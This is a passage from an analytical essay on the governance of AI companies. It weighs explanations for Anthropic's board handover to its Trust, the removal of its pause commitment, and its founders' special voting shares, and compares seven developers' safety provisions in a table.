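On the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. The same standard should apply to him, because counting his old friendships won't show how he will vote.

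### Anthropic hands over board seats

Anthropic's Trust received its majority of board seats gradually, and the dates fit an old schedule better than any recent change in ties. Under the 2024 certificate, fundraising could bring the date of the majority forward to eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. Lévesque (2026) reports in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that a single round raised $13 billion in September 2025. Eight months from then is May 2026, and Anthropic announced the majority on 14 April. The board may have made its determination on another date, but fundraising had clearly brought the handover forward.

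Neither historian's method predicts this. The founders' shares were worth far more than in 2023, so they had more to lose by letting outsiders choose most of the board. The trustees were also less closely tied to the founders' old circle by then. The simplest explanation is an agreement made years earlier. Anthropic could have tried to amend it first, as companies often do when an old promise becomes burdensome. It didn't, which is some evidence of conviction, though a company about to use its unusual governance to sell shares also had good reason to keep its word.

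The majority was less solid than the announcement suggested. loops infers by elimination that Chris Liddell, who joined in February 2026, was one of the Trust's four choices. Kingston first agreed, then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei. If Kingston is right, the outsiders' majority in April included a founder, although loops's list from October puts her among the directors whom ordinary shareholders elect. By loops's count, the Trust's appointees had been a majority of the sitting directors for only 38 days when Jay Kreps left on 22 May.

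### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Meanwhile, Anthropic was loosening its best-known commitment. The first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. It also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones, and SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. Version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause.

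*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, compares these revisions with Anthropic's valuation, which was about $4 billion at the first version and $380 billion at the third. It notes that "Every step happened at a higher valuation". This is true but proves little, because Anthropic's value rose so steadily that almost any revision, strict or lax, would have come at a higher valuation than the one before. Indeed, a later revision, version 3.2, tightened the policy by letting the Trust demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

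The network explanation does no better. The promise to pause disappeared thirteen months after Karnofsky arrived in January 2025. If friends from effective altruism make safety rules stricter, his arrival should have protected it. He may have prevented an even weaker policy, or he may have decided that the promise was unwise, but we can't tell which from a list of his connections.

Competition is the best rival explanation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to bind the company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The Centre for the Governance of AI largely accepted this argument and noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguards. It also warned that other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might do so again.

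OpenAI is a useful check because its owners and directors are different. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Not For Private Gain points out that the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 leaves out the commitment to stop development at critical capability and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI has kept the older framework in force but hadn't updated it in the 17 months to September 2026, despite promising to review it at least once a year. Since two companies with such different boards moved in the same direction, a shared pressure is a more likely explanation than the personal ties of either.

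But competition is partly a financial interest. A company that pauses alone may let less careful developers take the lead, and it will lose sales. Kaplan's argument would therefore appeal equally to someone worried about safety and someone who wants to protect a $380 billion valuation.

That same month, Anthropic showed that it would accept some losses when it refused to let the US military use its models without restrictions and lost a $200 million Pentagon contract. It told a court that the dispute put billions of dollars of revenue at risk. The essay's explanation is that customers can see and reward such a refusal but can't see a decision to delay training. This is the reassurance explanation again, and it predicts that promises about the use of a finished model will outlast promises about building the next one. One company's record over three years is consistent with this but is a weak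 test of it.

### Founders' votes arrive with the public

Self-interest predicts the founders' special share better than any other episode, because Anthropic issued it just as public investors were about to gain votes. Dario Amodei's stake was only about 2%. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, that was among the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. With ordinary shares alone, the seven founders could have lost control of the board seats that the Trust doesn't fill.

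Fashion could also explain the timing. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of all companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did, so a founder with no interest in safety would have had about an even chance of ending up with special votes.

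Copying other companies better explains why Anthropic's founders have extra votes than why those votes take the form they do. Founders elsewhere usually hold their own high-vote shares and can use them as they like. Anthropic's founders have to share one vote, and can lose it if they disagree or leave. Those limits suggest the founders were worried about one another as well as about investors, which would be understandable after what they had seen happen at OpenAI in 2023.

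### Seven developers

Comparing companies shows how people facing similar choices acted differently. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024, the month it announced a $6 billion funding round. At about the same time, Musk was suing OpenAI over its alleged departure from its own purpose. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in 2026. SpaceX, an ordinary for-profit corporation that Musk controls, has since gone public. xAI gave up its public benefit status despite having a tie to AI safety circles throughout, through Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI from the start.

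Google DeepMind is the most instructive case. Its founders, among them Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, were discussing the dangers of AI before OpenAI existed, and Jaan Tallinn was an early investor. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise of an ethics board, and they then spent years asking for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, so that a single company wouldn't control powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. The founders seem to have had both the conviction and the connections, but they had already sold their shares, so Google could refuse, and it had a large financial interest in the company.

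Meta has never had such a provision. Mark Zuckerberg controls the company through shares with extra votes, and its rules on dangerous models are in a company policy.

Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, says its business model protects safety from short-term commercial pressure, but it has published no charter that would let anyone enforce that protection. Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded, is reportedly a public benefit corporation in which she can outvote the rest of the board.

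In the table, a safety provision means a clause in a charter. Policies that a company can rewrite alone don't count.

| Developer | Founders' control | Outside capital | Drafters' ties to AI safety circles | Safety provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No special votes; the Foundation appoints directors | Very large; Microsoft had about 27% in 2025 | Strong in 2018, weaker by 2025 | Mission-only rule; committee that can halt releases |
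| Anthropic | Seven founders share 50.1% of the general vote | $141 billion raised by October 2026 | Strong | Trust elects most directors |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Large; now part of a listed company | Some | None known since it gave up public benefit status |
| Google DeepMind | None; Alphabet's founders control the parent | Alphabet pays for everything | Strong | None known; bid for independence failed |
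| Meta | Zuckerberg | Listed company | Few known | None known |
| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever leads; votes not public | About $3 billion by April 2025 | Strong; Sutskever co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team | None published |
| Thinking Machines | Murati reportedly outvotes the board | About $2 billion by July 2025 | Some, through former OpenAI and Anthropic staff | Public benefit purpose, reportedly |

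Only OpenAI and Anthropic give people other than the founders and investors real power over safety. Both had drafters with strong ties to AI safety circles, but so did DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence. Such ties therefore don't explain the difference on their own.

Several other explanations fit at least as well. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a single founder with a majority of the votes, whereas Musk, Zuckerberg and apparently Murati can each overrule everyone else at their companies. Both companies created their guardians, or the nonprofit that became one, before they had raised most of their money. Both needed to recruit researchers who distrusted ordinary companies. OpenAI has a nonprofit because it began as one, and the law made that hard to undo. Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI, so they may have copied what they liked about it and changed what they didn't.

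With two such companies out of seven, there are 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 possible pairs, so a trait that exactly two companies shared would match the right pair by chance 1 time in 21, or 4.8% of the time. That is just under the usual 5% threshold. But anyone who tried ten unrelated traits of this kind would have about a 39% chance of finding at least one perfect match, and it is easy to think of ten traits once you know which pair to match.

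The association between ties and guardians is far from the threshold, and the result depends mostly on who decides which ties are strong. If only the four companies with strong ties count, the probability that both companies with guardians would be among them by chance is 6 in 21, or 29%. If weaker ties also count, six of the seven companies qualify and the probability is 15 in 21, or 71%.

Collecting more facts about the same seven companies wouldn't help much, because the explanations overlap. To separate ties from founder control, for example, a researcher would want one company with strong ties and a single dominant founder, and another with no ties and divided control. Safe Superintelligence may be the first kind, though its votes aren't public. There is no example of the second. Four yes-or-no traits can combine in 16 ways, and seven companies can cover at most seven of them.

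The companies are also not independent of one another. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, and one of OpenAI's co-founders started xAI. Five of the seven companies are therefore either OpenAI or its offshoots, and whatever the offshoots' founders learned from OpenAI, good or bad, appears in the table several times.

Lévesque doubts that the last column matters much. She compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market", whatever their legal form. If Kolter's testimony is accurate, this is too strong as a claim about effect, because his committee held up some releases. But nobody has published a comparable list of delays at Google, which has no such committee. Google may have delayed models just as often because its managers or lawyers were worried, in which case OpenAI's provision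 would have made less difference than the testimony suggests.
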